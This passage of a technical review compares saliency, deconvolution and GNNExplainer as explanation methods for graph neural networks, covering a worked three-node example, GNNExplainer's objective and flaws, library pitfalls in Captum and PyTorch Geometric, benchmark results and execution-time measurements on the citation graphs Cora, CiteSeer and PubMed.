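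Later papers disagree about the randomisation tests. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method that leaves the gradients unmodified was sensitive to randomised parameters, in line with Adebayo and colleagues. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the original tests do not separate the model's effect on the saliency map from other influences. On tasks designed to remove these confounders, guided backpropagation did as well as the plain gradient.

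The objection matters for graphs because the links also affect the scores. If the random second-layer weights in the three-node network were 1 and −1, the plain gradients would be 2, 2 and 3 instead of 4, 5 and 7. The target would still rank first because it has the most paths. A graph explainer could therefore look insensitive to the model when part of the similarity between its scores for trained and random networks comes from the graph. Deconvolution on a two-layer GCN fails the parameter test by construction, because it ranks the neighbours the same way for a trained network and a random one.

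### Does shallow depth explain the similarity?

In deletion tests by Llorente and colleagues, saliency, deconvolution and guided backpropagation gave almost the same results, unlike in computer vision. The researchers suggest as a plausible explanation that the differences between the methods build up from layer to layer, which would make them large in deep image networks and small in shallow graph networks. They leave testing this to future research.

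The three-node network is evidence that depth isn't the whole explanation, because it has one layer of ReLUs and the score of b still ranges from 2 to 5 depending on the rule. In the analysis by Nie and colleagues, a small random network also has a single ReLU layer, yet guided backpropagation returns the image and saliency returns noise. Adding layers barely changes this. A shallow network gives the rules fewer places to differ, but a single ReLU layer can be enough to make their results differ.

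Similar activity across neighbouring nodes may be a better explanation. In the three-node network, the rules disagree only because of b, the only node with a negative sum. If b's feature were −0.5 instead of −2, the sums at t, a and b would be 2.5, 3 and 0.5, the same units would be active everywhere, and all three rules would give scores of 4, 4 and 6. Documents that cite each other often share a subject and some vocabulary, so a trained GCN may well activate similar units for them. This is also a conjecture, but it is easy to check. If it is right, the methods should differ most for documents whose neighbours belong to other classes, and a ranking by path weight alone should do about as well as saliency in a deletion test.

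### A trap in the Captum library

Captum, an explanation library for PyTorch, offers both methods, but a common way of writing a ReLU disables them. PyTorch provides ReLU both as a module, torch.nn.ReLU, an object stored in the model, and as a function, torch.nn.functional.relu, which the model's code calls directly. Captum's *Deconvolution* documentation page warns that with the functional form, gradients "are not overridden appropriately".

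Captum's source code goes through the model's modules and attaches a hook, a piece of code that runs during the backward pass, to each torch.nn.ReLU. For deconvolution, the hook clips the signal that arrives at the ReLU. For guided backpropagation, it clips the signal after the ReLU's own derivative has removed the inactive units. A functional ReLU call is not a module, so it gets no hook. The signal passes through with its ordinary derivative, and the result is a plain gradient. On the three-node network, both methods would then return 4, 5 and 7.

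When the code finds no ReLU activations to hook, it raises no error and still prints its usual message about setting hooks on them. Graph users can have the same problem with PyTorch Geometric's *Source code for torch_geometric.explain.algorithm.captum_explainer*, which wraps both Captum methods. The fix is to create the ReLU as a module in the model's constructor and call that module in the forward pass. Comparing the scores with plain saliency on several nodes is a useful check, but identical scores do not prove that the hooks are missing, since the three rules can agree when neighbouring nodes activate the same units.

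The near-equal results for saliency and deconvolution in the Ericsson study are unlikely to be due to deconvolution falling back to the plain gradient. A few of the published figures for the two methods differ slightly, and they would be identical if deconvolution had fallen back throughout.

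## GNNExplainer

Saliency and deconvolution take their scores from one backward pass, whereas GNNExplainer runs a small optimisation for every prediction. It adjusts a mask, a set of numbers that multiply parts of the graph, so that the model still predicts the same class from as little of the graph as possible. A high final mask value marks an edge, node or feature as important. Rex Ying and colleagues at Stanford University introduced the method in *GNNExplainer* for any network that works by message passing, including GCN and GAT.

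### Masking the three-node network

Suppose the mask covers the features of the neighbours a and b but not t's own. A mask value of 0 replaces a neighbour's feature with zero but keeps its edges. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−output)), turns the output into a probability of class one.

| Neighbour features kept | Sums at t, a and b | Output | Probability of class one | −log of that probability |
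|---|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 1, 3, −1 | 5 | 0.993 | 0.0067 |
| a only | 3, 3, 1 | 14 | 0.999999 | 0.000001 |
| b only | −1, 1, −1 | −4 | 0.018 | 4.02 |
| neither | 1, 1, 1 | 6 | 0.998 | 0.0025 |

Masking node b raises the output from 5 to 14 because b's negative feature was lowering it. Masking node a lowers the output to −4 and flips the class. Deleting node a gave −6, but masking keeps its edges, which still carry t's own feature back to t. Masking both neighbours gives an output of 6, slightly more than the original.

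### From mutual information to a soft mask

Ying and colleagues define importance through mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let $G_S$ be a subgraph of the target's computation graph, $X_S$ the features of its nodes, and Y the class, with probabilities given by the model. The best explanation is the subgraph that solves

$$\max_{G_S}\; MI(Y,(G_S,X_S)) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid G=G_S, X=X_S)$$

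H is entropy, which is zero when the model puts all its probability on one class and highest when every class is equally likely. The trained model is fixed, so H(Y) does not depend on the choice of subgraph. Maximising the mutual information therefore means minimising the conditional entropy:

$$H(Y \mid G=G_S, X=X_S) = -\mathbb{E}_{Y \mid G_S,X_S}\left[\log P_\Phi(Y \mid G=G_S, X=X_S)\right]$$

$P_\Phi$ is the probability that the model assigns. A limit $|G_S| \le K_M$ keeps the explanation small.

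Ying and colleagues write that minimising this entropy in effect maximises the probability of the predicted class, which is true only as long as the class doesn't flip. With only b's feature kept, the three-node network gives class one a probability of 0.018. The entropy is then 0.09, against a maximum of 0.69, so the subgraph looks like a good explanation even though the model now confidently predicts the other class. For users who ask why the model chose a particular class, Ying and colleagues replace the entropy with a cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of that class's probability, and this is the version they optimise. In the same case it equals 4.02, a high loss.

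A search over subgraphs is still impossible in practice. A computation graph with 30 edges has more than a billion of them. Ying and colleagues therefore let each edge be partly present, with a strength between 0 and 1. They interpret the strengths as probabilities: each edge appears in a random subgraph independently of the others, an assumption called mean-field. The aim becomes a low average entropy over subgraphs drawn from this distribution $\mathcal{G}$:

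$$\min_{\mathcal{G}}\; \mathbb{E}_{G_S \sim \mathcal{G}}\; H(Y \mid G=G_S, X=X_S)$$

Estimating the average would require many runs of the model, so they move it inside the entropy and run the model once, on the average graph:

$$\min_{\mathcal{G}}\; H(Y \mid G=\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{G}}[G_S], X=X_S)$$

Ying and colleagues justify this by Jensen's inequality, assuming that the entropy is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the graph, and call the new quantity an upper bound on the old one. For a convex function, though, Jensen's inequality gives a lower bound, because the value at the average never exceeds the average of the values. A low value on the average graph therefore does not guarantee a low value on the actual subgraphs. They also concede that neural networks are not convex. They rely instead on experience, reporting that the optimisation often reaches good explanations when they add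 penalties.

The three-node network shows how large the gap can be. If each neighbour's feature is present with probability one half, the four cases in the table are equally likely, and the average of the last column is 1.01. On the average graph, where both features have half their strength, the output is 6 and the loss is only 0.0025, because this calculation omits the one case in which the class flips.

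The final objective replaces the strengths with a matrix M of unrestricted numbers, which a sigmoid σ squeezes into the range from 0 to 1:

$$\min_{M}\; -\sum_{c=1}^{C} \mathbf{1}[y=c]\, \log P_\Phi\left(Y=y \mid G=A_c \odot \sigma(M),\, X=X_c\right)$$

Here y is the class to explain, $A_c$ is the adjacency matrix of the computation graph, $X_c$ holds its features, and ⊙ multiplies matrices entry by entry.

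### Penalties and the optimisation loop

Ying and colleagues add a size penalty on the sum of the mask values, which favours small explanations. They also add an entropy penalty, $H(m) = -m\log m - (1-m)\log(1-m)$ for each mask value $m$, which is highest at 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1, so it pushes each value towards 0 or 1. The appendix gives the size penalty a weight of 0.005 and the feature penalty a weight of 0.1. It also lists a penalty based on the graph Laplacian, a matrix built from links and degrees, but PyTorch Geometric's version omits this penalty.

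The loss in PyTorch Geometric's *Source code for torch_geometric.explain.algorithm.gnn_explainer* is

$$L = -\log P_\Phi(y) + 0.005 \sum_e m_e + \overline{H(m_e)} + \overline{m_i} + 0.1\, \overline{H(m_i)}$$

where $m_e$ are the mask values of the edges, $m_i$ those of the nodes or features, and a bar denotes an average. For one prediction the algorithm runs as follows:

1. Take the class to explain and keep the model's weights fixed.
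2. Give every edge, node or feature in the mask a random raw score close to 0. The standard deviation is 0.1 for nodes and features. For edges it is the square root of 2/N in a graph of N nodes, about 0.03 on Cora.
3. Pass the raw scores through the sigmoid, which puts the mask values near 0.5 at the start.
4. Multiply the messages or features by their mask values and run the model.
5. Compute the loss. On the first pass, leave out the penalties and note which elements have a gradient of exactly zero, because the model does not use them.
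6. Run a backward pass and update the raw scores with Adam, a form of gradient descent that scales the steps for each parameter separately.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6, for 100 passes in total at a learning rate of 0.01 by default.
8. Return the sigmoid of the raw scores, with 0 for the unused elements.

PyTorch Geometric's documentation for *torch_geometric.explain.algorithm.GNNExplainer* gives the default step count and learning rate. The method is slow because it runs a hundred forward and backward passes. Llorente and colleagues needed 3,069 seconds to explain a GATv2 model's predictions for every Cora node, compared with 28 seconds for saliency.

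The defaults also limit how far mask values can move from 0.5. Adam normally changes a parameter by at most about the learning rate per step, so a raw score that starts near 0 can reach roughly 1 or −1 in 100 steps, which the sigmoid turns into 0.73 or 0.27. Ying and colleagues report a learning rate of 0.001 and 100 to 300 steps, which would keep the values between about 0.43 and 0.57. In both cases the mask ranks the edges but does not come close to switching any of them off.

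Ying and colleagues then select the explanation by thresholding the scores. They use the highest threshold that still leaves an explanation of at least size $K_M$, and keep the connected component that contains the target. They set $K_M$ to the size of the correct explanation on synthetic graphs, where they knew it, and to 10 on real ones. PyTorch Geometric's algorithm returns the scores without this step.

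### Variants under one name

Studies that report results for "GNNExplainer" often use different masks.

| Variant | One number for each | Numbers on Cora | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge mask | edge | 10,556 | Ying and colleagues |
| Shared feature mask | feature, the same at all nodes | 1,433 | Ying and colleagues |
| Node mask | node | 2,708 | Llorente and colleagues |
| Node-by-feature mask | feature of each node | 3.9 million | Nerini and colleagues |

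The original method and the version in DGL, another Python library for graph networks, both learn an edge mask and a shared feature mask together. A shared feature mask cannot show which neighbour mattered. In the three-node network, where each node has one feature, the mask is a single number m that scales all three features, and the output is 5m.

Feature masks have a problem with zeros. Multiplying a feature that is already zero by a mask changes nothing, even if the zero was important to the prediction. Ying and colleagues solve this by replacing a masked feature with a random value Z from the same feature's distribution in the data:

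$$X = Z + (X_S - Z) \odot F$$

Where the feature mask F is 1, the original value remains, and where it is 0, the random value replaces it. PyTorch Geometric's code instead multiplies the features by the mask. With a node-by-feature mask on a citation graph, the mask entry for any word a document lacks therefore has a gradient of zero, and the word gets a score of 0, as in gradient×input.

GNNExplainer's measured performance can depend on which mask is evaluated. In Nerini and colleagues' node-classification tests, which used feature and edge scores from the same runs, its faithfulness was 0.90 for features and 0.54 for edges, the latter little better than a random ranking.

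Llorente and colleagues also replace the mask values with the raw scores from before the sigmoid, so that high values don't bunch up near 1 and become hard to compare. The sigmoid preserves order, so this changes the spacing of the scores but not their ranking. However, a raw score of 0 corresponds to a mask value of 0.5, so an element that PyTorch Geometric sets to 0 because it is unused would rank above every element with a negative raw score unless the user removes it first.

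### Sufficiency and necessity

An explanation is sufficient if the model still predicts the class from the explanation alone, and necessary if removing it changes the class. *On the Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency of Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) places GNNExplainer among the methods that look for sufficient explanations. GNNExplainer runs the model only on what the mask keeps when computing its objective, although Ying and colleagues motivate mutual information by removal, writing that a node is a good explanation if taking it away sharply lowers the probability of the prediction.

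In the three-node network, the class term alone leads to a sensible explanation, because it is lowest, at 0.000001, when the mask keeps a and drops b. PyTorch Geometric also adds a size penalty, which is the average value of the node mask with a weight of 1, so keeping a, one of the two neighbours, adds 0.5 to the loss. Dropping a as well raises the class term by only 0.0025, so the empty mask has the lowest total loss unless the penalty's weight is below about 0.005.

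Gradient descent would move towards that empty mask from the start. With both values at 0.5, the class term pushes a's value up with a force of about 0.02, while the penalty pushes it down with a force of 0.5. Adam scales each parameter's steps separately, so the scores of a and b would fall at almost the same speed and finish near 0.27. Their final order would depend mostly on the random starting values.

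The empty mask is sufficient, since t's own feature is enough for class one. But removing a alone flips the class, so a reader of the empty mask would wrongly conclude that a does not matter. This is likely to be common on citation graphs. Llorente and colleagues note that deleting neighbours may leave the class unchanged, because the importance may lie in the node itself. For every such node, an empty mask is sufficient.

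Sufficient explanations can also be too large. Cai and colleagues give the example of a chat group that a model labels as sports lovers. An explanation that is only sufficient may cover nearly the whole group, snack lovers included, while one that is only necessary may name a few soccer fans and leave out many of the basketball fans. They propose to measure both properties at once by the probability that the class changes without the explanation and stays the same with it. This probability is hard to compute, so they optimise a lower bound:

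$$\max\{0,\; P(\text{class changes without it}) + P(\text{class stays with it alone}) - 1\}$$

If removing a neighbour means setting its feature to zero, node a scores 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 in the three-node network. The empty explanation scores 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, and node b also scores 0.

Cai and colleagues' method, NSEG, searches for the explanation with the highest lower bound on the probability of being both necessary and sufficient. In their experiments, its explanations were the most necessary and sufficient of those compared. They also describe two earlier attempts to improve on GNNExplainer. CF-GNNExplainer looks for the smallest change to the graph that flips the prediction, so it addresses only necessity. CF² aims for both necessity and sufficiency, but the user has to set the balance between them.

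### The original experiments

Ying and colleagues tested GNNExplainer mainly on synthetic graphs containing small planted patterns, or motifs, that determine a node's class. BA-Shapes is a random network of 300 nodes, with a few highly connected hubs, to which they attached 80 five-node "houses" and added some random edges. A node's class depends on whether it is at the top, middle or bottom of a house, or outside any house. BA-Community joins two such graphs and gives the nodes random features. Tree-Cycles and Tree-Grid attach six-node rings or three-by-three grids, respectively, to a binary tree.

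The correct explanation for a node in a motif is the set of edges in that motif. Ying and colleagues treated each explainer's edge scores as predictions of which edges belong to the motif, and compared GNNExplainer with two baselines. GRAD, which is similar to edge saliency, is the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the adjacency matrix. ATT is the average attention weight of each edge in a separately trained GAT. GNNExplainer outperformed the baselines by 17.1 per cent on average and by up to 43.0 per cent on Tree-Grid. On real molecules it also identified carbon rings and the chemical groups NH₂ and NO₂, which chemists know to cause mutations.

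Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Faithful and Consistent Explanations for Graph Neural Networks*, reran GNNExplainer on three-layer GCNs and compared its results with baseline figures from earlier publications. They measured the probability, in per cent, that a motif edge scores higher than an edge outside the motif, which is 50 for a random ranking.

| Dataset | GRAD | ATT | GNNExplainer |
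|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 88.2 | 81.5 | 93.1 |
| Tree-Grid | 61.2 | 66.7 | 86.2 |
| Infection (shortest path to an infected node) | 74.0 | not reported | 92.2 |
| Mutag (molecules) | 78.3 | 76.5 | 74.9 |

GNNExplainer leads by a wide margin on Tree-Grid and Infection and by a small one on BA-Shapes, but it comes last on the molecules. So even by the measure its inventors chose, it does not always beat gradient saliency.

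A more basic objection to the measure is that the model need not use the planted motif. A network might recognise the top of a house from the degrees of two or three nodes and ignore the remaining edges. An explainer that reports this faithfully then scores lower than one that highlights the whole house. Llorente and colleagues add that explainers exist because nobody knows what a network has learned, whereas people who score against a planted answer assume that they do know. In *Probing GNN Explainers*, Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju (2021) credit Faber and colleagues with pointing out the mismatch and building three benchmarks to avoid it.

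Zhao and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a network trained on deliberately biased data. They attached three kinds of motif to three kinds of base graph and trained a model to name the motif. In the biased data, each motif usually came with the same base graph, so a model could succeed by looking at the base. The model trained on this data reached 99.4 per cent accuracy on similar graphs but only 76.5 per cent on graphs without that pairing, so it was relying partly on the base. PGExplainer, a close relative of GNNExplainer that shares its objective, still pointed to the motif when applied to this model. Its explanations scored 0.748, about as high as the 0.711 for a model trained without the bias, and would have counted as a success on a benchmark with planted answers.

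### How the optimisation fails, and proposed repairs

Several masks can satisfy the objective almost equally well. If the mask in the three-node network also covers t's feature, keeping t alone gives an output of 6 and keeping a alone gives 8. Both explanations are sufficient and the same size, so gradient descent may settle on either, depending on where it starts. The entropy penalty increases this dependence because it pushes each mask value towards whichever of 0 and 1 is nearer, and that can be a matter of chance at the start.

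Zhao and colleagues give an example from a model that judges the sentiment of film reviews, with words as nodes. One review predicted that the film would win no academy awards but would "definitely win some hearts", and the model rated it positive. On one run GNNExplainer highlighted that phrase. On another it highlighted "win academy awards", which the review said the film would not do. Fixing the random seed would make the result repeatable but would not show which run was right. Nerini and colleagues advise running a method like this several times before relying on its scores.

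A mask can also create graphs unlike any in the model's training data. A GCN is not trained on edges at 0.4 strength, and a molecule without some of its bonds may be chemically impossible. The class term can then be low for reasons unrelated to how the model handles the original graph.

Zhao and colleagues propose fixing both problems by adding a term to the loss that compares the model's internal states on the masked graph with those on the original. This favours explanations that lead the model to the same class through a similar computation. In the simpler version, the term is the squared distance between the states. The second version clusters the states of many nodes or graphs into about 20 groups and compares the distances to the group centres, which takes account of how the states are distributed. With the second version, GNNExplainer's score rose from 93.1 to 97.1 on BA-Shapes, from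 86.2 to 92.4 on Tree-Grid and from 74.9 to 78.9 on Mutag, and its explanations varied less between runs.

The repair does not guarantee that explanations are necessary. In the three-node network, t's two hidden units are 1 and 0 in the original graph and also when both neighbours are masked. If only neighbour a is kept, they are 3 and 0. Comparing t's states would therefore favour the empty mask over the one that keeps a.

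Li and Saúde (2020), in *Explain Graph Neural Networks to Understand Weighted Graph Features in Node Classification*, object that GNNExplainer draws the random values that replace masked features only once, before the optimisation, so another draw can produce a different feature mask. Each further draw would mean repeating the optimisation. They suggest dropping the feature mask and measuring how far the predicted probability falls, on average, when random values replace one feature. This needs only forward passes, so many draws take little compute.

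The penalty weights matter as much as the random draws, and their defaults differ between libraries. PyTorch Geometric sets the entropy penalty on edges to 1 and the size penalty to 0.005, while DIG, another library for graph learning, sets both to 0.001. Two studies that run GNNExplainer with default settings can therefore use entropy penalty weights that differ by a factor of a thousand.

A single set of loss weights does not suit every node. PyTorch Geometric sums the size penalty over the edges, so at the start, when all mask values are near 0.5, the penalty is 0.05 for a node with 20 edges in its computation graph and 2.5 for a node with 1,000. The class term does not grow with the number of edges. The PyTorch Geometric documentation recommends adjusting the penalty's weight to the average number of neighbours in the data, especially if that average is higher than in the original experiments.

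Li and Saúde replace part of the penalty with a constraint that the masked weights of a node's edges sum to one, which rules out an empty mask. They also observe that the highest-scoring edges may not connect to the target, so they add an entropy term on the target's own edges to keep at least one of them. If the two neighbour masks in the three-node network had to sum to one, the class term would push a's value to 1 and b's to 0, the answer that the size penalty had suppressed. However, when the model classifies a target from its own features, the constraint gives some neighbour a high score even if none of them matters.

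## Execution time and memory

Saliency and deconvolution each need one forward and one backward pass to explain a prediction, though deconvolution handles ReLUs differently in the backward pass. GNNExplainer needs one of each for every optimisation step, so with PyTorch Geometric's default of 100 steps it should take about 100 times as long as saliency.

### Why targets cannot share a pass

An image explainer can process a hundred pictures in one backward pass because the pictures share no pixels. Nodes in a graph, however, share inputs, which causes a problem that Llorente and colleagues call gradient mixing in their 2026 paper on parallel computation. A backward pass starts from a single number, so explaining two nodes at once means adding their class scores, and the gradient of that sum is the sum of the two nodes' gradients.

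The three-node network shows the effect. Node a also has an output, 6 + 2 = 8, from its own contribution and t's. Explaining t and a together gives the last column of this table:

| Feature | Gradient of t's output | Gradient of a's output | Gradient of both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| t | 7 | 4 | 11 |
| a | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| b | 5 | 2 | 7 |

Nobody can recover the two separate columns from the merged one. The merged scores also rank a above b, although b has the larger gradient for t. Gradients with opposite signs partly cancel.

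GNNExplainer also has trouble explaining several predictions in one batch, because each node's single mask value would have to serve all of them. Methods that alter the inputs and measure the effect on the output have the same problem, since changing a shared neighbour affects several predictions at once. Llorente and colleagues think those methods could be adapted, but gradient methods depend on how the software computes derivatives.

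Mixing is hard to avoid even with carefully chosen targets, because in a two-layer network the computation graphs of any two targets up to four links apart share at least one node. The safe default is to explain one node at a time.

### The cost of explaining every node

Llorente and colleagues derive the total cost for a graph with n nodes, m edges and F features per node. In one layer, the model sends a message along each edge and then updates each node, which takes on the order of mF + nF operations. Most graphs have at least as many edges as nodes, so the edge term dominates and the cost is O(mF), a notation that ignores constant factors. A forward and a backward pass through L layers cost O(LmF), and L is a small constant. Repeating this for each of the n nodes gives

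$$O(nmF)$$

GNNExplainer multiplies nmF, the product of the numbers of nodes, edges and input features, by its number of steps. Counting each edge in both directions, nmF is about 41 billion for Cora and about 870 billion for PubMed, or 21 times as much.

The factor m assumes that every pass covers the whole graph, but only the computation graph affects the prediction. In *GNNShap*, a paper on a rival explainer, Akkas (2024) counted the edges that can carry a message to a test node in a two-layer network. The average was 46 on Cora, 22 on CiteSeer and 82 on PubMed, whose full graph has 88,648 edges. If the explainer first extracts each node's computation graph, the total running time grows with the number of nodes times the average size of these graphs. Akkas notes that PyTorch Geometric's GNNExplainer runs on the full graph unless the user extracts the computation graph first.

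### Measured times

Llorente and colleagues timed each explainer on every node of the three citation graphs. They used an NVIDIA Tesla V100 graphics processor (GPU) with 16 GB of memory and averaged three runs. These are the total times in seconds without any parallel computation:

| Graph and model | Saliency | Deconvolution | GNNExplainer | GNNExplainer ÷ saliency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, GCN | 16.96 | 17.01 | 1,903.56 | 112 |
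| Cora, GATv2 | 28.40 | 27.32 | 3,069.01 | 108 |
| CiteSeer, GCN | 21.96 | 21.56 | 2,340.40 | 107 |
| CiteSeer, GATv2 | 35.65 | 35.61 | 3,816.54 | 107 |
| PubMed, GCN | 294.67 | 283.01 | out of memory | – |
| PubMed, GATv2 | 401.21 | 403.32 | out of memory | – |

On Cora with a GCN, saliency takes about 6 milliseconds per node and GNNExplainer about 0.7 seconds. Explaining every node in the graph takes 17 seconds with saliency and 32 minutes with GNNExplainer.

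The execution times of saliency and deconvolution differ by at most about 4 per cent, and neither is consistently faster. Timings of the same set-up vary by about as much or more. Llorente and colleagues list 3,069 seconds for GNNExplainer on Cora with GATv2 in one table and 3,086 in another. With the graph split into 128 parts, the times are 128 and 141 seconds respectively. Speed is therefore no reason to prefer saliency or deconvolution over the other.

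Llorente and colleagues do not state how many steps they ran, but GNNExplainer took about 110 times as long as saliency, which fits the default of 100 steps if each step takes slightly longer than a saliency explanation. The extra time would go to applying the mask, computing the penalties and updating the raw scores. Earlier timings by Akkas support this reading. With 200 steps, GNNExplainer needed 96.41 seconds to explain 100 Cora nodes, against 0.35 seconds for saliency, a ratio of 275. This ratio is more than double the first for twice the steps, so the overhead per step was larger in that set-up.

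Using fewer steps reduces the running time proportionally, but it keeps the mask values even closer to 0.5. After 50 steps, they would lie between about 0.38 and 0.62.

GATv2 takes about 1.6 times as long as GCN on Cora and CiteSeer with every explainer. Both layers have the same O(mF) cost, but GATv2 also computes an attention score and a softmax weight for every edge, which adds a constant factor that big-O notation omits. On PubMed the ratio is only about 1.4.

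The formula is a poor guide to how time grows on small graphs. It implies that one pass over CiteSeer should take 2.2 times as long as one over Cora, because CiteSeer has many more features, but saliency's time per node on a GCN rose only from 6.3 to 6.6 milliseconds. On PubMed, where the formula gives 2.9 times Cora's time, saliency took 14.9 milliseconds. Most of the time on Cora and CiteSeer is probably fixed overhead, such as launching each GPU operation from Python. Akkas's measurements are consistent with this. After extracting the computation graphs, GNNExplainer took between 94 and 98 seconds per 100 nodes on all six graphs tested, although the average computation graph ranged from 25 to 858 edges.

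### The memory failure on PubMed

Llorente and colleagues could not run GNNExplainer on PubMed because it needed more than their GPU's 16 GB of memory. The method itself should not need that much. Like saliency, it keeps only one pass in memory at a time, plus the mask and the quantities Adam stores for each mask value. Even a mask with one number for every feature of every PubMed node has only 9.9 million entries. With its gradient and Adam's two running averages, it would take about 160 MB in single precision, or 1% of the GPU's memory. Their mask has just one number per node, so it takes far less.

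Akkas ran GNNExplainer on 100 PubMed nodes in 96 seconds on a 24 GB GPU, after extracting their computation graphs. GNNExplainer also ran on Reddit, which has about 115 million edges, when Akkas sampled each target's neighbours. The failure in the Ericsson study is therefore probably due to the implementation rather than the method. It is still an obstacle for users who run the library on a full graph, and saliency and deconvolution did not have this problem.

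### Other benchmarks

Nerini and colleagues timed single explanations on a newer NVIDIA A100 GPU with 80 GB, using 100 predictions per task and dataset and averaging over GCN and GAT models. For node classification, saliency and deconvolution took about 0.01 seconds and GNNExplainer took 0.87 seconds. GNNExplainer was thus about 87 times slower, but because the 0.01 is rounded, the true ratio could be anywhere from 58 to 174. Its 0.87 seconds lies between the 0.7 seconds per node that Llorente and colleagues measured for Cora with a GCN and the 1.1 seconds they measured with GATv2.

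Their benchmark also covered node regression and two tasks on edges. Across all four tasks, GNNExplainer took 0.87 to 2.74 seconds per explanation, while saliency and deconvolution took 0.01 to 0.03. Integrated gradients took 0.3 to 1.3 seconds because it computes a gradient at many points between the baseline and the input. Although it is a gradient method, its running time is much closer to GNNExplainer's, which was two to three times as long, than to saliency's. The number of passes determines the running time, whatever the type of explainer. SmoothGrad with 100 noisy copies therefore takes about 100 times as long as saliency if the copies run one after another.

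Older measurements by Shin and colleagues on GAT models gave similar ratios. For 10,000 nodes of a large citation graph, saliency and guided backpropagation each took 232 seconds, while GNNExplainer took 8 hours and 18 minutes, 129 times as long. On two small synthetic graphs with three-layer models, GNNExplainer took 135 and 158 times as long.

### Partitioning the graph

Llorente and colleagues get around gradient mixing by splitting the graph into parts that share no nodes. Their method has three steps:

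1. A program called METIS divides the nodes into c clusters of similar size while cutting as few edges as possible. The user chooses c.
2. Each cluster gets back copies of the nodes and edges it has lost, as many links out as the model has layers. A node near a cluster's border then has its surroundings again, and the clusters stay disconnected from one another.
3. The explainer takes one original node from each cluster and explains them all in a single run. It repeats this until every node has had its turn.

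The number of runs falls from n to the size of the largest cluster, about n/c. Each run costs more, because the copies add r edges to the original m. The method saves time if

$$\frac{n}{c}(m+r)F < nmF, \qquad \text{that is, if} \qquad c > \frac{r}{m} + 1$$

With 16 clusters on Cora, the copies add 7.7 times the original number of edges. Since 16 is more than 8.7, partitioning should pay off, with a speed-up of 16/8.7, or about 1.8. The measured gains for a GCN on Cora were much larger:

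| Clusters | Extra edges, as a multiple of the original | Speed-up from the formula | Saliency (s) | GNNExplainer (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 16.96 | 1,903.56 |
| 16 | 7.7 | 1.8 | 2.89 | 299.03 |
| 32 | 11.5 | 2.6 | 2.02 | 194.01 |
| 64 | 17.4 | 3.5 | 1.55 | 130.85 |
| 128 | 28.6 | 4.3 | 1.52 | 100.70 |

With 128 clusters, GNNExplainer ran 19 times faster and saliency 11 times faster, while the formula predicted a speed-up of 4.3. Llorente and colleagues attribute the difference to the Python loop over the nodes, which is slow compared with the optimised code inside each pass. Partitioning shortens this loop. On PubMed, where each pass involves more computation, the measurements are closer to the formula. With 16 clusters, the formula predicts a speed-up of 1.4, and saliency ran 2.2 times faster.

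The speedup requires more memory. At 128 clusters, METIS cuts half of Cora's edges, and the graph with all its copies has almost 30 times as many edges as the original. The increase depends on how well a graph splits. CiteSeer needed 10 times its original edges in copies at 128 clusters, and GNNExplainer's running time on a GCN fell from 2,340 seconds to 59. PubMed needed 10 times its original edges at only 16 clusters, and Llorente and colleagues stopped there because of GPU memory. They advise using as many clusters as memory allows. That advice suits GNNExplainer better than saliency, which gained almost nothing on Cora between 64 and 128 clusters and slowed slightly on CiteSeer, from 1.17 to 1.28 seconds.

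Partitioning does not eliminate the difference in execution time between the methods either. With 128 clusters, GNNExplainer still took six times as long as saliency did without partitioning.

### Trading accuracy for memory

To save memory, Llorente and colleagues also tried restoring each cut edge only with a certain probability, which they call dropout reconstruction. With 16 clusters on Cora and half the cut edges dropped, the extra edges fell from 7.7 to 1.8 times the original number, and saliency on a GCN took 1.85 seconds instead of 2.89.

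Dropping edges distorts some of the explanations. Llorente and colleagues rescaled the scores for each target to run from 0 to 1 and counted an explanation as affected if any node's score moved by more than 0.2. In this example, 22 per cent of saliency's explanations were affected. With 128 clusters and no edges restored, the share was 72 per cent. Nobody can tell in advance which edges are safe to drop, because that would require the scores the method is meant to compute.

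With every edge restored, no saliency or deconvolution score on the three graphs changed by more than 0.2, but many GNNExplainer scores did, probably because GNNExplainer starts from random values.

### Stacking computation graphs

A simpler way to avoid mixing is to extract each target's computation graph and process these small graphs together without connecting them. A neighbour shared by two targets then appears in both graphs and has a separate gradient in each. By Akkas's averages, 128 such graphs from Cora would contain about 5,900 edges in total, fewer than the 10,556 in the original graph. The explainer could handle 128 targets at a time without the extra memory that partitioning needs.

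Llorente and colleagues did not time this alternative. They compared partitioning only with explaining one node after another, and they suggest that future methods might do without clusters. Akkas used the same arrangement to run the model on many altered copies of one target's graph, which was 12 to 104 times faster than running the copies one by one, depending on the dataset. Building the batches takes time, and Akkas needed a special procedure to reduce it. A GCN also needs the degree factors of the original graph, because the outermost nodes of each piece lose some of their links when the piece is cut out.

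Shin and colleagues found the same trade-off between memory and speed in their own explainer, which combines attention weights. For 400 nodes of a synthetic graph, the version that computes all scores as one large matrix took 0.48 seconds, while the version that works through the targets in turn took 23.8 seconds. The matrix version ran out of memory on the large citation graph.

### When the difference matters

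The difference between 6 milliseconds and 0.7 seconds rarely matters for a single prediction. Nerini and colleagues propose that an interactive dashboard should return an explanation within 100 to 300 milliseconds, while a batch job over historical data can take seconds to minutes per explanation and an audit can take hours. By these limits, GNNExplainer is too slow for the dashboard but fast enough for the other two uses. It also meets their general limit of 5 seconds per explanation.

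The difference becomes large when every node needs an explanation. Llorente and colleagues have telecommunications and power networks in mind, where a model may make a prediction for each node. At the speeds measured on Cora with a GCN, explaining every node in a million-node graph on one GPU would take 1.7 hours with saliency and about eight days with GNNExplainer. This assumes the time per node stays the same, which requires extracting each node's computation graph. If the model makes new predictions every day, GNNExplainer would need at least eight GPUs to explain them all.

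GNNExplainer's scores depend on its random start, so a careful user runs it several times, whereas saliency and deconvolution need only one run. Nerini and colleagues measure stability by comparing up to 100 pairs of explanations for the same prediction. If every pair needs two new runs, 100 pairs take 200 runs, or nearly three minutes at 0.87 seconds each. They suggest comparing every run with every other instead, so that 15 runs form 105 pairs and take about 13 seconds. Tuning the penalty weights multiplies the time again, since each setting needs its own set of runs.

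## How well each method finds the neighbours and edges the model uses

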